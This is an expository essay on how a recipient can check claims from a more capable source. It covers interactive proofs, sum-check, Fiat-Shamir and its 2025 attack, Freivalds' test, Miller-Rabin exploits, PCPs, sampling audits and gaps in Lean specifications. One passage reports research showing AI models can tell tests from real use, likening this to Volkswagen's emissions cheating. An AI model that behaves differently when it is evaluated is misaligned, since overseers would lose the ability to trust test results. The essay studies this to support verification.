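A chess player who is told that a certain move is best is not much better off than before. Suppose the player could tell in a minute whether any given move was the best. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so the player could find the best one by testing each in turn, which would take at most about 35 times as long as checking one move. The same reasoning applies to any bare answer. When there are few possible answers, the recipient can try them all, and a source who only says "yes" or "no" can never save more than half the work. Lu's factor was different because there were far too many primes to try.

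A source can support a chess move by showing what to do after each reply, but the number of lines to check grows quickly with the number of moves. If the opponent has about 30 replies each time, a forced checkmate in two moves has 30 lines to check, a mate in three has 900, and a mate in ten has about 20 trillion. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to work out who wins at chess grows exponentially as the board gets larger, whereas the hypothesis about 3-SAT remains unproven.

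With computer programs, checking can even be harder than finding. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. A source could send a complicated program that does halt, and the recipient could have no practical way to confirm that it does.

The usual reply is that the recipient can ask for a program that obviously halts, such as one whose only loop counts down from 1,000, or for a program with a proof that it halts, and reject anything else. Similarly, multiplying two secret primes is easy, and confirming that the product has exactly two prime factors can be very hard, but whoever multiplied them can reveal the primes.

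This reply seems right about the recipient's safety, but a recipient who accepts only what comes in checkable form will turn away many true claims, some of which have no such form. One example is the claim that a certain program never halts. The program works through every proof from the standard axioms of mathematics and halts if it reaches a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, it runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem of 1931 nobody can prove this from those axioms. Such programs can be small. The Busy Beaver numbers measure how long a program of a given size can run before halting. Aaronson reports that Elliot Glazer showed that the number for Turing machines, a simple kind of program, with 230 internal states cannot be determined from the standard axioms.

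A source can also have true answers but no proof that others could check. Some quantum computing experiments produce samples from a probability distribution that ordinary computers cannot reproduce in a reasonable time. Checking these samples directly takes an ordinary computer exponential time, which Aaronson, in *Updates!*, calls the central problem of the current experiments.

The reply also helps less with claims that something is absent. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture to a short contradiction, which was enough to show that Lean's kernel had a bug. Showing that a kernel has no bugs of that kind takes a much longer argument, like the formal proofs that came with the checkers con-leche and con-ron. Many of the claims people most want to check have this form, such as that a contract has no loophole or that a drug has no serious side effect.

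### Asking questions

Vera, an archivist, has maps of two underground railways with 200 stations each. The maps use different languages and styles, and she wants to know whether the two networks have the same layout. They do if each station on one map can be paired with a different station on the other, so that two stations are neighbours on one map exactly when their partners are neighbours on the other. Mathematicians call such networks isomorphic. Paul, who is far better at puzzles than Vera, tells her that the layouts are different.

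If he had told Vera that they were the same, he could have given her the pairing as a certificate. There is no obvious certificate that they are different, and she would have about 8 × 10^374 possible pairings to rule out.

She decides to test him instead. Out of his sight, she tosses a coin to choose one of the maps, replaces the station names with the numbers from 1 to 200 in a random order, and redraws the network. Then she asks Paul which map she started from. If the layouts differ, he can always work out the answer. If they are the same, her drawing could equally well have come from either map, so he has to guess, however clever he is. Vera runs the test 20 times, and Paul is right every time. Someone guessing would manage that about once in a million attempts, so she has excellent reason to believe that the layouts differ, though she doesn't know where.

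Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published this protocol in 1986. It is an example of an interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had introduced the year before. Vera is the verifier and Paul is the prover, and her check is sound against any strategy of his because she keeps the coin toss secret. An actual archivist would not need Paul, since software can now compare most pairs of real networks quickly. László Babai independently introduced a version of interactive proofs in which the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses as they happen, and he named the two parties Arthur and Merlin. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser soon showed that anything a verifier can check with secret coins, Arthur can check with public ones, using a different protocol.

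Vera's method uses a special feature of networks, and for a few years it was unclear what else could be checked by questioning. Fortnow and Sipser published evidence in 1988 that made interactive proofs for "no" answers to 3-SAT look unlikely. At the end of 1989, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a method for constructing such proofs, and within weeks Adi Shamir extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers a verifier can check by questioning a single prover of unlimited power. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

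PSPACE contains every problem in NP, and the same problems with "yes" and "no" swapped. It also contains questions about who wins a game with a limit on the number of moves. Chess players could in principle check a claim that White can force a win within 100 moves, even though a written proof would be far too long to read. They would need a prover who could play perfectly and answer questions about algebra.

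### The sum-check protocol

The questions about algebra come from the sum-check protocol, which Lund and colleagues discovered. It lets a verifier check the total of a long list of numbers without adding them up.

One example is the formula f = x1·x2 + x3, where each variable can be 0 or 1. The eight combinations give the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the prover claims that they add up to 6. Both parties do all their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 106 becomes 5. This loses no information about the total, because eight values of at most 2 each cannot add up to more than 16.

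The prover first leaves x1 as an unknown, X, and adds up f over the four combinations of the other two variables. The four terms are 0, 1, X and X + 1, so the prover sends 2X + 2. The verifier checks that the values of this formula at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 2 and 4, add up to the claimed total of 6. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for X. The result is 12, so the prover must now show that f adds up to 12 when x1 is 5 and the other variables run over 0 and 1. The prover and verifier repeat these steps for x2 and then x3.

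| Variable | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Random challenge | Next total to justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2X + 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 | 12 |
| x2 | 10X + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 7 | 71 |
| x3 | X + 35 | 35 + 36 = 71 | 9 | 44 |

At the end no sum remains, so the verifier computes f(5, 7, 9) = 5 × 7 + 9 = 44. This matches, so the verifier accepts the claim.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 7. Sending 2X + 2 would expose the false claim at once, since 2 + 4 is not 7. The prover has to send a false formula whose two values add up to 7, such as 3X + 2. At the challenge 5, this formula gives 17, but the true total is 12, so the prover has to lie again to justify 17.

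| Variable | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Random challenge | Next total to justify | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3X + 2 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| x2 | 15X + 1 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 7 | 106, which becomes 5 | 71 |
| x3 | 36X + 35 | 35 + 71 = 106, which becomes 5 | 9 | 359, which becomes 56 | 44 |

Every earlier check passes, but the verifier then calculates f(5, 7, 9) and gets 44 instead of 56. This single calculation, which the verifier can do alone, exposes the lie.

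A prover who sends a false formula can escape detection only if the challenge happens to be a number at which the false and true formulas agree. Both formulas are straight lines, and because 101 is prime, two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible challenges. The prover therefore has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping with each variable, and at most a 3 in 101 chance overall, or about 3%. This limit holds however the prover lies, even with unlimited computing power.

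By the rule for updating beliefs given earlier, one pass at that error rate would raise a claim's probability from 1% to only about 25%. Running the protocol again with fresh challenges multiplies the error rates, so two passes would raise the probability to 92% and four to 99.99%. A larger prime works even better.

With three variables, the verifier could just as well have added up the eight numbers. The protocol becomes useful when there are many variables, because each new one doubles the length of the sum but adds only one round of questions. For example, a host might have to choose guests from 300 people under rules such as "invite Anna, or invite Boris, or leave out Clara". That rule becomes the formula 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)c, where each variable is 1 if that person is invited and 0 if not. The formula equals 1 if a guest list satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the formulas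 for all the rules together gives 1 for each list that satisfies every rule and 0 for any other. The total over all possible lists is therefore the number that satisfy every rule, so claiming that no such list exists means claiming that the total is zero.

There are about 2 × 10^90 lists, but the verifier needs only 300 rounds of questions and one calculation at the end. The prover's formulas now contain higher powers of X, so a false formula can agree with the true one at more than one challenge, though at no more than 15 if no guest appears in more than 15 rules. If the prime is larger than 2^300, two different counts cannot leave the same remainder, and the chance of accepting a false claim is less than 1 in 10^86. The verifier can therefore check the "no" that seemed to have no certificate, provided a prover is there to answer the questions.

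### What the method demands of the source and the question

The prover in this example must add up 2 × 10^90 terms or find a shortcut. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 is the right kind of shortcut because it counts solutions, but it is far too slow at this size. IP = PSPACE therefore shows what a recipient could check if a source had the answer, and for many of these questions no such source exists.

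In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a protocol for more ordinary provers. They subtitled their paper "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", after the people without magic in Harry Potter. The protocol covers long calculations that can be split among many processors so that few steps have to follow one another. It arranges the calculation in layers and uses sum-check to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the one beneath it, down to the original data, which the verifier can look up. Any prover who can do the calculation can answer the verifier's questions with a manageable amount of extra work, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the data. This brings the method closer to the cases that matter for deference, in which a source has done something large but possible and the recipient has only a laptop.

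Both protocols also need a formal question. The verifier has to know f well enough to work out f(5, 7, 9), where the inputs have no meaning in terms of guests and invitations. Nobody has a formula like this for whether a historian has read the archives fairly or a drug is safe for pregnant women. People can still put questions to a historian, and good questions often expose a bluffer, but no theorem limits how often a skilful bluffer will succeed. (Researchers who work on debate between AI systems hope to extend the guarantees in that direction.)

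A further restriction is that a check may convince only the person who ran it. Vera knows she tossed the coin in secret, but if she publishes the 20 drawings and Paul's 20 correct answers, a reader cannot rule out that she told him what to say. A record of a sum-check conversation has the same weakness. A prover who knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5 could support the false total of 7 by sending 58X + 25. This gives 25 when X is 0 and 83 when X is 1, which sum to 108, or 7 modulo 101. When X is 5 it gives 315, or 12 modulo 101, which is the true total for that value of X. From then on the prover could tell the truth and pass every remaining check.

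So the conversation convinces only the person who chose the challenges, or someone who trusts that person, and it isn't a transferable proof in Easwaran's sense. This can be an advantage, as when a customer uses a related protocol to show a bank that she knows a secret without giving the bank anything it could use to impersonate her. But it is a serious drawback for science, since each reader would have to question the source again.

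### Taking the verifier out of the conversation

Amos Fiat and Shamir proposed a way round this in 1986. Their method replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash function, a fixed public procedure that turns any text into a number that looks random. In the example, the prover would write down the claimed total of 6 and the formula 2X + 2, put both through the hash function, and use the output as the first challenge. The prover would get the next challenge by hashing everything written so far, including the second formula. The prover can then publish the whole record, and anyone can recompute the challenges and check it without questioning the prover.

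The prover can no longer pick a formula to suit a known challenge, because changing the formula changes the challenge. But the prover can still try different formulas in private. With a total of 7 and a modulus of 101, there are 100 false first formulas that agree with the true one somewhere, and each has about a 1 in 101 chance of producing the challenge it needs. A prover who tries them all has about a 63% chance of finding one that works. Practical systems make this infeasible by using far more possible challenges than any computer could search.

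That defence assumes that a cheat can do no better than keep trying. Cryptographers have proved that Fiat and Shamir's method is sound for protocols like sum-check if the hash function behaves like a random table that everybody can consult. A real hash function is a short program that anyone can run, so it cannot be a random table. Researchers had known since the early 2000s that this difference could make the method unsound, but their examples were artificial protocols built to fail, and many engineers thought the method was safe for natural ones.

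Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed otherwise in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025). They attacked a widely studied protocol based on one designed by Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum. Versions of it were in practical use. Such a protocol certifies a program's output, and companies have used proofs of this kind to vouch for batches of cryptocurrency transactions. The prover claims an output, and the check compares it with the real one at a challenge from the hash function.

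Khovratovich and colleagues wrote a program that contains the hash function. As it runs, it works out which challenge the check will use, then adjusts its real output to differ from the claimed output but agree with it at that one challenge. The prover then tells the truth about everything else. This is like choosing 58X + 25 to suit a challenge of 5, except that the program being checked makes the adjustment. The attack works whichever hash function the designers choose. The researchers also showed how to rewrite any program so that it does the same job but lets the prover get a false output accepted.

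The attack works only if the program can compute the hash function and the prover can influence how the program is written. Designers can guard against it by limiting the programs they certify or by choosing a hash function too complicated for those programs to compute. A recipient who reads the program may also notice that it contains a hash function for no good reason, although many honest programs contain one too.

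The attack did not exploit a flaw in the algebra of sum-check. If a verifier picks the challenges at random during the conversation, any prover still has at most a 3 in 101 chance of getting a false claim accepted. A reader of the published record must also make an assumption about the hash function, and for this protocol that assumption was false for years while people relied on it.

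## Checking a sample instead of the whole

In the sum-check protocol, the verifier calculates one value of a formula and reaches a reliable verdict on a sum of 2 × 10^90 terms. People also rely on partial checks. A referee judges a whole proof by reading the doubtful parts closely and skimming the rest. A client who has found no mistakes in an accountant's first few tax returns judges the accountant reliable and stops checking the later ones.

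### One false step in ten thousand

Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps, one of them false, and a reader checks 100 steps at random. The reader will miss the false step 99% of the time. If the reader initially gave the theorem a 1% chance of being true, finding nothing wrong should raise that only to 1.01%. To have a 99% chance of finding the false step, the reader would have to check 9,900 steps, which saves almost no work.

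If the proof had 100 false steps, checking 100 steps at random would turn up at least one of them about 63% of the time. Random sampling is a good way to measure how common mistakes are. That is enough for the user of an encyclopedia, where a wrong date in one entry does little harm to the others, but not for someone checking a proof, which a single false step can ruin.

Madhu Sudan's *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (2009) points out that anyone can build a "proof" of a false statement with just one well-hidden error, and mentions the old proofs that 1 = 2. One of them starts by letting a and b both equal 1:

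1. a = b
2. a² = ab
3. a² − b² = ab − b²
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
5. a + b = b
6. 2b = b
7. 2 = 1

Five of the six steps are correct, but the step from line 4 to line 5 divides both sides by a − b, which is zero.

Referees do better than random sampling because they check the steps that look difficult, where honest authors are most likely to make mistakes. This helps less when the argument comes from a search that keeps whatever passes the referee, because any mistake that survives will be in a step that looks easy.

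### Making one mistake show up everywhere

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To get the entry in row 3 and column 5 of a product AB, you multiply each number in row 3 of A by the matching number in column 5 of B and add the results. If both matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, the product has a million entries and each takes 1,000 multiplications, so the usual method takes a billion multiplications.

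Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give an example of an error that an older, simpler check misses. The check compares the total of each row and column with its correct value. Matrix A has the rows (2, 3) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (1, −6) and (1, 6). Their product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). If a memory fault swaps the product's columns, the computer outputs the rows (6, 5) and (6, 7). The row totals are still 11 and 13, and both column totals are still 12, so the check does not detect the swap.

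To check a reported product of two matrices, A times B, Freivalds' test uses a coin toss to decide whether to include each column of the reported product, then adds up the included columns. It then adds up the same columns of B and multiplies A by that sum. If the reported product is right, the two results always match.

| Columns that come up heads | Total from the reported product | Total from A and B | Result |
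|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| First only | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | Fail |
| Second only | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | Fail |
| Both | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | Pass |

The test catches this mistake half the time, and any other mistake at least half the time. Suppose a large product has a wrong entry in column 7. We can pair the possible outcomes of the coin tosses so that the two in each pair differ only in whether column 7 comes up heads. Within each pair, including column 7 changes the gap between the two answers in the wrong entry's row by the size of the mistake. The gap therefore cannot be zero for both outcomes, so at most one of them misses the mistake.

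Each trial multiplies a table by a single column of numbers three times. For 1,000-by-1,000 tables that takes about three million multiplications, so 20 trials take about 60 million, or 6% of the work of multiplying the tables again. A wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 trials. Recalculating 20 randomly chosen entries out of the million would miss a single wrong entry 99.998% of the time.

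Freivalds' test does so much better because it samples totals rather than individual entries. Each total combines about half the columns, so a single wrong entry makes at least half of the possible totals wrong. A version in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* picks one random number r and multiplies the columns by r, r², r³ and so on, doing all the arithmetic modulo a prime. If the prime is about 2 × 10^18, a wrong product of this size passes for at most 1,000 values of r, so one trial has less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of missing a mistake.

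### Who picks the test numbers

The Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed between 1976 and 1980, checks whether a number is prime. To test 91, subtract 1 to get 90 and halve it to get the odd number 45. Then pick a number below 91, called the base, raise it to the 45th power, and find the remainder after dividing by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90. With base 2 it is 57, which proves that 91 is not prime. With base 9 it is 1, so 91 passes, even though it equals 7 × 13. (If the number before the one being tested can be halved more than once, the test also looks at what happens when the remainder is repeatedly squared.)

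A prime passes the test with every base, but 91, which is 7 × 13, also passes with 18 of the 90 possible bases. Rabin proved that an odd number that is not prime passes with at most a quarter of the bases. Testing ten random bases therefore brings the chance of mistaking such a number for a prime below one in a million, and testing 40 brings it below one in 10^24.

Easwaran contrasts this with the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. People have checked every even number up to at least 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, but nobody knows how likely a false conjecture would be to survive that many checks. Similar evidence in number theory has misled people before. A standard formula overestimates the number of primes below x for every x that anyone has checked directly, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it sometimes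 underestimates the number.

Easwaran also distinguishes the Miller–Rabin test from a lottery. Before the draw, someone with one of a million tickets can be as sure of losing as someone who has seen a number pass the test with ten bases can be that it is prime. But the ticket holder would have the same evidence if the ticket were going to win, whereas a number that was not prime would almost certainly have failed the test.

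The limit of a quarter applies only if the recipient picks the bases at random. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, examined how encryption software tests numbers supplied by an attacker. OpenSSL, a widely used library, advertised a failure rate below one in 10^24. The researchers built non-prime numbers of 2,048 binary digits that passed its test one time in 16. OpenSSL used very few trials on numbers that long, because a random non-prime number of that length almost never passes even those few. The advertised rate was accurate for random numbers but not for numbers designed to pass.

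Another library, GNU GMP, picked its bases using only the number it was testing, so an attacker could work them out in advance. Albrecht and colleagues built a non-prime number that always passed 15 trials, the recommended minimum. Four more libraries took their bases from a fixed list, and the researchers found non-prime numbers that these libraries would accept as prime however many trials they ran. An attacker who gets such a number accepted may be able to read messages that users think are secure.

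Readers of a mathematical paper can't tell how the author picked the bases either, which is why Easwaran denies that such an argument is transferable. Jackson replies in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (2009) that it is, on any suitable definition. Fallis accepts in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* (2011) that the community's goals matter, but denies that transferability explains mathematicians' complete rejection of such proofs. A recipient who only wants to know whether the number is prime can avoid this dispute by picking new bases and rerunning the test, which takes a fraction of a second.

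### Reading a few bits of a proof

Freivalds' test saves calculation, but the recipient still has to read all three tables. In the early 1990s Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved the PCP theorem, named after "probabilistically checkable proof". It shows how to rewrite any formal proof in a redundant format that a recipient can test by reading only a fixed number of bits at random places, however long the proof is.

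Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, imagines a mathematician who circulates a proof of the Riemann hypothesis several thousand pages long. If the proof were written in the new format, reading three bits of it would expose a false claim almost half the time. Reading 300 bits, about as much information as 38 letters of ordinary text, would cut the chance of missing a false claim to around one in 10^30. A valid proof almost always passes the three-bit check and always passes the longer one.

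The rewriting starts with a computer translating the question "does this statement have a proof of this length?" into a 3-SAT problem, like the party rules described earlier. A guest list that satisfies every rule then corresponds to a proof. But as Trevisan (2004) explains in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, the usual translation makes it easy to write a guest list that breaks only one rule even if the statement has no proof, and someone who checks rules at random will probably miss the broken rule.

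The PCP theorem provides a different translation. If no guest list satisfies all the new rules, every list breaks at least a fixed share of them. If that share were one in ten, checking 132 rules at random would miss every broken rule less than once in a million attempts, whether there were a thousand rules or a trillion.

Error-correcting codes, which engineers use to protect messages from noise, illustrate how a small difference can spread like this. For example, the messages 2, 1, 1 and 2, 1, 0 differ only in the last number. To encode them, we turn them into the formulas 2 + x + x² and 2 + x, then write down each formula's value for every x from 0 to 10, modulo 11.

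| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + x + x² | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 + x | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The encoded messages differ in ten of 11 places, so checking one place at random will almost always tell them apart.

A cheat could also write down a string that doesn't encode anything, so the recipient has to test whether the string is close to a proper encoding. In one code that Arora describes, the entries at any two positions must add up to the entry at the sum of those positions. The recipient picks two positions at random and checks this. If the string differs from every proper encoding in 20% of its places, it will fail the check at least 10% of the time, and the recipient can repeat the check to make catching it more likely.

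The redundancy used to make the rewritten proof extremely long. Sudan estimates that an early three-bit version might have turned a proof of length n into one of length around n to the power of a million. For a proof of 1,000 characters, the new length would be a number with about three million digits. Later versions produce proofs only modestly longer than the original, though they require the recipient to read more bits.

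The larger obstacle is that the original proof must be in a formal language. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets this requirement, but one checker went through all of it in just over three minutes, so there was little need to sample it. Most arguments are in ordinary language and usually make each point only once. Some everyday evidence has a kind of redundancy. For example, a false invoice may conflict with a bank statement or a stock count, and auditors look for such conflicts. But a careful fraudster can forge matching records, and no theorem guarantees that a fixed share of the company's papers will then be inconsistent.

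### Judging a source by some of its answers

Random sampling works much better for the accountant's client, who is sampling answers. Suppose a source answers 10,000 questions, and a recipient checks 300 at random and finds them all correct. If 1% of the answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 would be about 5%, so the recipient can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

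| Answers checked, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Reducing the limit to a tenth takes ten times as many checks. In Freivalds' test, by contrast, every extra trial at least halves the chance of missing a mistake, so 20 trials were enough to bring that chance below one in a million.

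If the source commits to all 10,000 answers before the recipient chooses which to check, a set with 100 or more wrong answers will pass the audit less than 5% of the time, whatever the source does. So the audit is a sound check, in the sense used earlier, of the claim that fewer than 1% of the answers are wrong.

That claim allows up to 99 wrong answers and doesn't identify them. An argument that needs 70 of the answers to be right would have only about an even chance of succeeding if each independently had a 1% chance of being wrong.

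A low error rate can also hide bad performance on the answers that matter most. Suppose one machine in 1,000 has a certain fault, and a source misjudges 1% of faulty machines and 1% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 machines, it will report about 11 as faulty, and ten of those will be sound. Only 9% of its fault reports are correct, even though it is right about 99% of all machines.

The audit also depends on the source not knowing which answers the recipient will check. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Testing more cars in the laboratory would only have made people more confident in the wrong figure.

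AI models may be able to do something similar. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. Given one of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but the recipient loses one protection, which is the model's inability to distinguish tests from real use.

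### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A random audit can support trust in answers the recipient left unchecked to save time, since any of them could have been drawn. It can't do this for answers the recipient has no way to check, because those could not have been included in the sample. Trusting the source on those questions also requires assuming that it is about as reliable on them as on the ones the recipient can check.

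Sometimes there is a good reason to assume that a source that is reliable on the questions people can check is also reliable on the others. Goldman's novice can trust an astronomer about an eclipse in 2130 partly because astronomers use the same equations for distant eclipses as for ones that people can soon observe. Nobody understands an AI model's method well enough to say that it works the same way on both kinds of question. There is also reason to expect models to be less reliable on questions people can't check, because developers train them heavily on problems with automatic checks, such as mathematics with a numerical answer and code that must pass tests.

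By spring 2025, the best models did well in mathematics competitions where each answer is a single whole number. Ivo Petrov and colleagues then asked experts to grade models' full written proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the marks, and every other model they tested got less than 5%. So the models' success with numerical answers had not carried over to the reasoning behind them.

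The gap soon narrowed. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires written proofs. These results count against any general rule that reliability always carries over or that it never does. Someone who saw only the numerical answers had no good way to tell that the proofs were poor in March or that they had improved by July.

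The Riemann proof of November 2026 shows a similar difference within one project. Checkers accepted every line of the formal proof, but Alpöge warned that his account of some of the ideas, taken from a machine-written summary, might make no sense. His point was that the successful check of the proof gave him no assurance about the summary, not that the summary was wrong.

Researchers can only measure accuracy on questions that somebody can grade. Petrov's experts could judge the proofs, even though many users of the models could not. Such studies can help a patient whose doctor uses an AI system, since specialists can grade a random sample of the cases that the patient can't judge. They help much less with questions that no available expert can grade. For those, researchers can check whether errors become more common as questions get harder, and guess how far the trend continues.

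### When a sample is enough

Checking a sample can give the recipient a reason to believe a particular claim that doesn't depend on the source's record, provided that a false claim would fail a known share of the possible tests and the recipient picks the tests at random after the source has committed to the claim. Freivalds' test meets both conditions. The Miller–Rabin test also meets them when its bases are random, but not when they are predictable.

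A random audit of a source's answers meets both conditions for a claim about its error rate. But a recipient who then believes an unchecked answer is relying on the source's general reliability. That reliability gives the recipient a reason, sometimes an excellent one, but relying on it is still ordinary deference. The reason also weakens the more the question differs from those the recipient could have checked.

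## Whether the thing checked is the thing claimed

Whether a recipient checks all of a proof or only a well-chosen sample, the check concerns one exact statement. This hardly matters for a factor of RSA-260, because nobody is likely to misunderstand what it means for one number to divide another. But a proof assistant checks a statement in a formal language, while the recipient usually wants to believe a claim they would state in ordinary words. The difference between the two statements is the specification gap, and it remains even if the checker never accepts a false proof.

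### The wrong twins

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many such pairs. Suppose a source offers a machine-checked proof. The file defines two different primes p and q as twins if (p − q)² is at most 4. On paper this works well enough. It lets in 11 and 13, because (11 − 13)² = 4, and keeps out 7 and 13, because (7 − 13)² = 36. (It also lets in 2 and 3, but one extra pair makes no difference to whether there are infinitely many.)

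In Lean, though, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 7 − 13 is 0. Its square is also 0, so 7 and 13 count as twins, as do any two different primes when the smaller comes first. To prove that there are twins beyond any given number, the source now needs only Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean's kernel would be right to accept this theorem, and the proof would be just as easy if the real conjecture were false.

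Contradictory assumptions have a similar effect. Any statement about all numbers that are both above 3 and below 2 is true, because there are no such numbers.

### What a reviewer has to read

According to Lean's reference manual, a theorem Lean accepts follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. A reviewer therefore starts with the statement and reads the definition of every term in it, then the definitions behind those, until reaching ones that other people have already vetted. The reviewer can't rely on names. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can give the name TheRiemannHypothesis to a statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, and that a user can replace Lean's standard numbers or arithmetic with something else. The reviewer also has Lean list the axioms the proof uses. Any that the user added need as much scrutiny as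 the statement, because a false axiom can make anything provable.

The reviewer can skip nearly everything else. If the faulty definition of twins appeared only in the middle of a proof, and not in the final theorem, it would do no harm, because the kernel would still have confirmed that the theorem follows. So the part that needs human judgement is usually short. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines, while Alpöge's proof takes 17 million. Problems on Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems are supposed to be ones that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of extra setup.

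So some people can still avoid deferring at this level. A number theorist who could never have found the proof can read those few lines and judge whether they state the hypothesis. People who don't know what a complex number is have to rely on the experts who vetted the statement.

The part to review is sometimes long. Mehta reported in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a standard algebraic geometry reference of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. People will use such a library for its definitions as much as for its theorems, so a wrong definition anywhere could mislead somebody.

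A research paper with a dozen results falls in between. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the paper, so the author can confirm the assumptions one at a time. For one paper, this spared the author from reading the proofs in about 26,000 lines of code. The tool also marks assumptions that the paper left implicit, which an author could otherwise easily miss.

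### How often translations go wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how well AI systems translate mathematical statements from English into Lean. A statement can have several correct translations, so the researchers could not use an answer key. Instead, they had a judge decide whether each translation was faithful, and people reviewed every rejection. Of the statements the researchers' own agent produced, 87.2% compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well formed, but the judge accepted only 57.7% as faithful. The reviewers confirmed 23.8 points of that 29.5-point gap, so at least 27% of the agent's compiling statements misstated the original.

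Every system in the study had such a gap, and the smallest was 1.3 points. A system that rarely wrote anything Lean would accept could not have a large gap, so a small gap is not always a good sign.

These rates are for statements that nobody has yet tried to prove, and keeping only those with proofs can increase the share that are unfaithful. Suppose a source writes formal versions of 100 hard conjectures. Seventy are faithful, 20 contain a mistake that makes them unprovable, and ten contain a mistake that makes them trivially true. If the source proves one of the faithful statements and all of the trivial ones, then ten of its 11 verified theorems misstate the conjectures they were meant to formalize.

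People make these mistakes too. Since 2021, researchers have compared theorem-proving programs using miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identified 16 statements in it that nobody could prove as written, because of slips such as missing brackets or the wrong function from Mathlib. Other statements were easier than the original problems. An unprovable statement makes a program look worse than it is, but it can't lead anyone to believe a falsehood, because no proof of it will pass. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because a program can prove it and get credit for a problem it hasn't solved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of miniF2F and four similar collections, reports statements with contradictory assumptions and others that went wrong because subtraction stopped at zero, as in the twin prime example.

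When a formalisation differs from the original proof, the original is sometimes at fault. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalise part of a famous result about what a verifier can learn by questioning provers who share quantum entanglement. The work took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines. One of the main difficulties was "statement drift", in which the agents' version of a theorem gradually moves away from the intended one. But some of the differences from the published proof corrected its side conditions and intermediate error bounds. A reviewer who finds a mismatch knows where to look, but still has to work out which version is wrong.

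### When the claim is a whole paper

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, can blow up in finite time. The proof came as a written paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they do not match. To control a given number of derivatives of one function, the written proof needs bounds on four more derivatives of another, while the Lean proof needs bounds on five more. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

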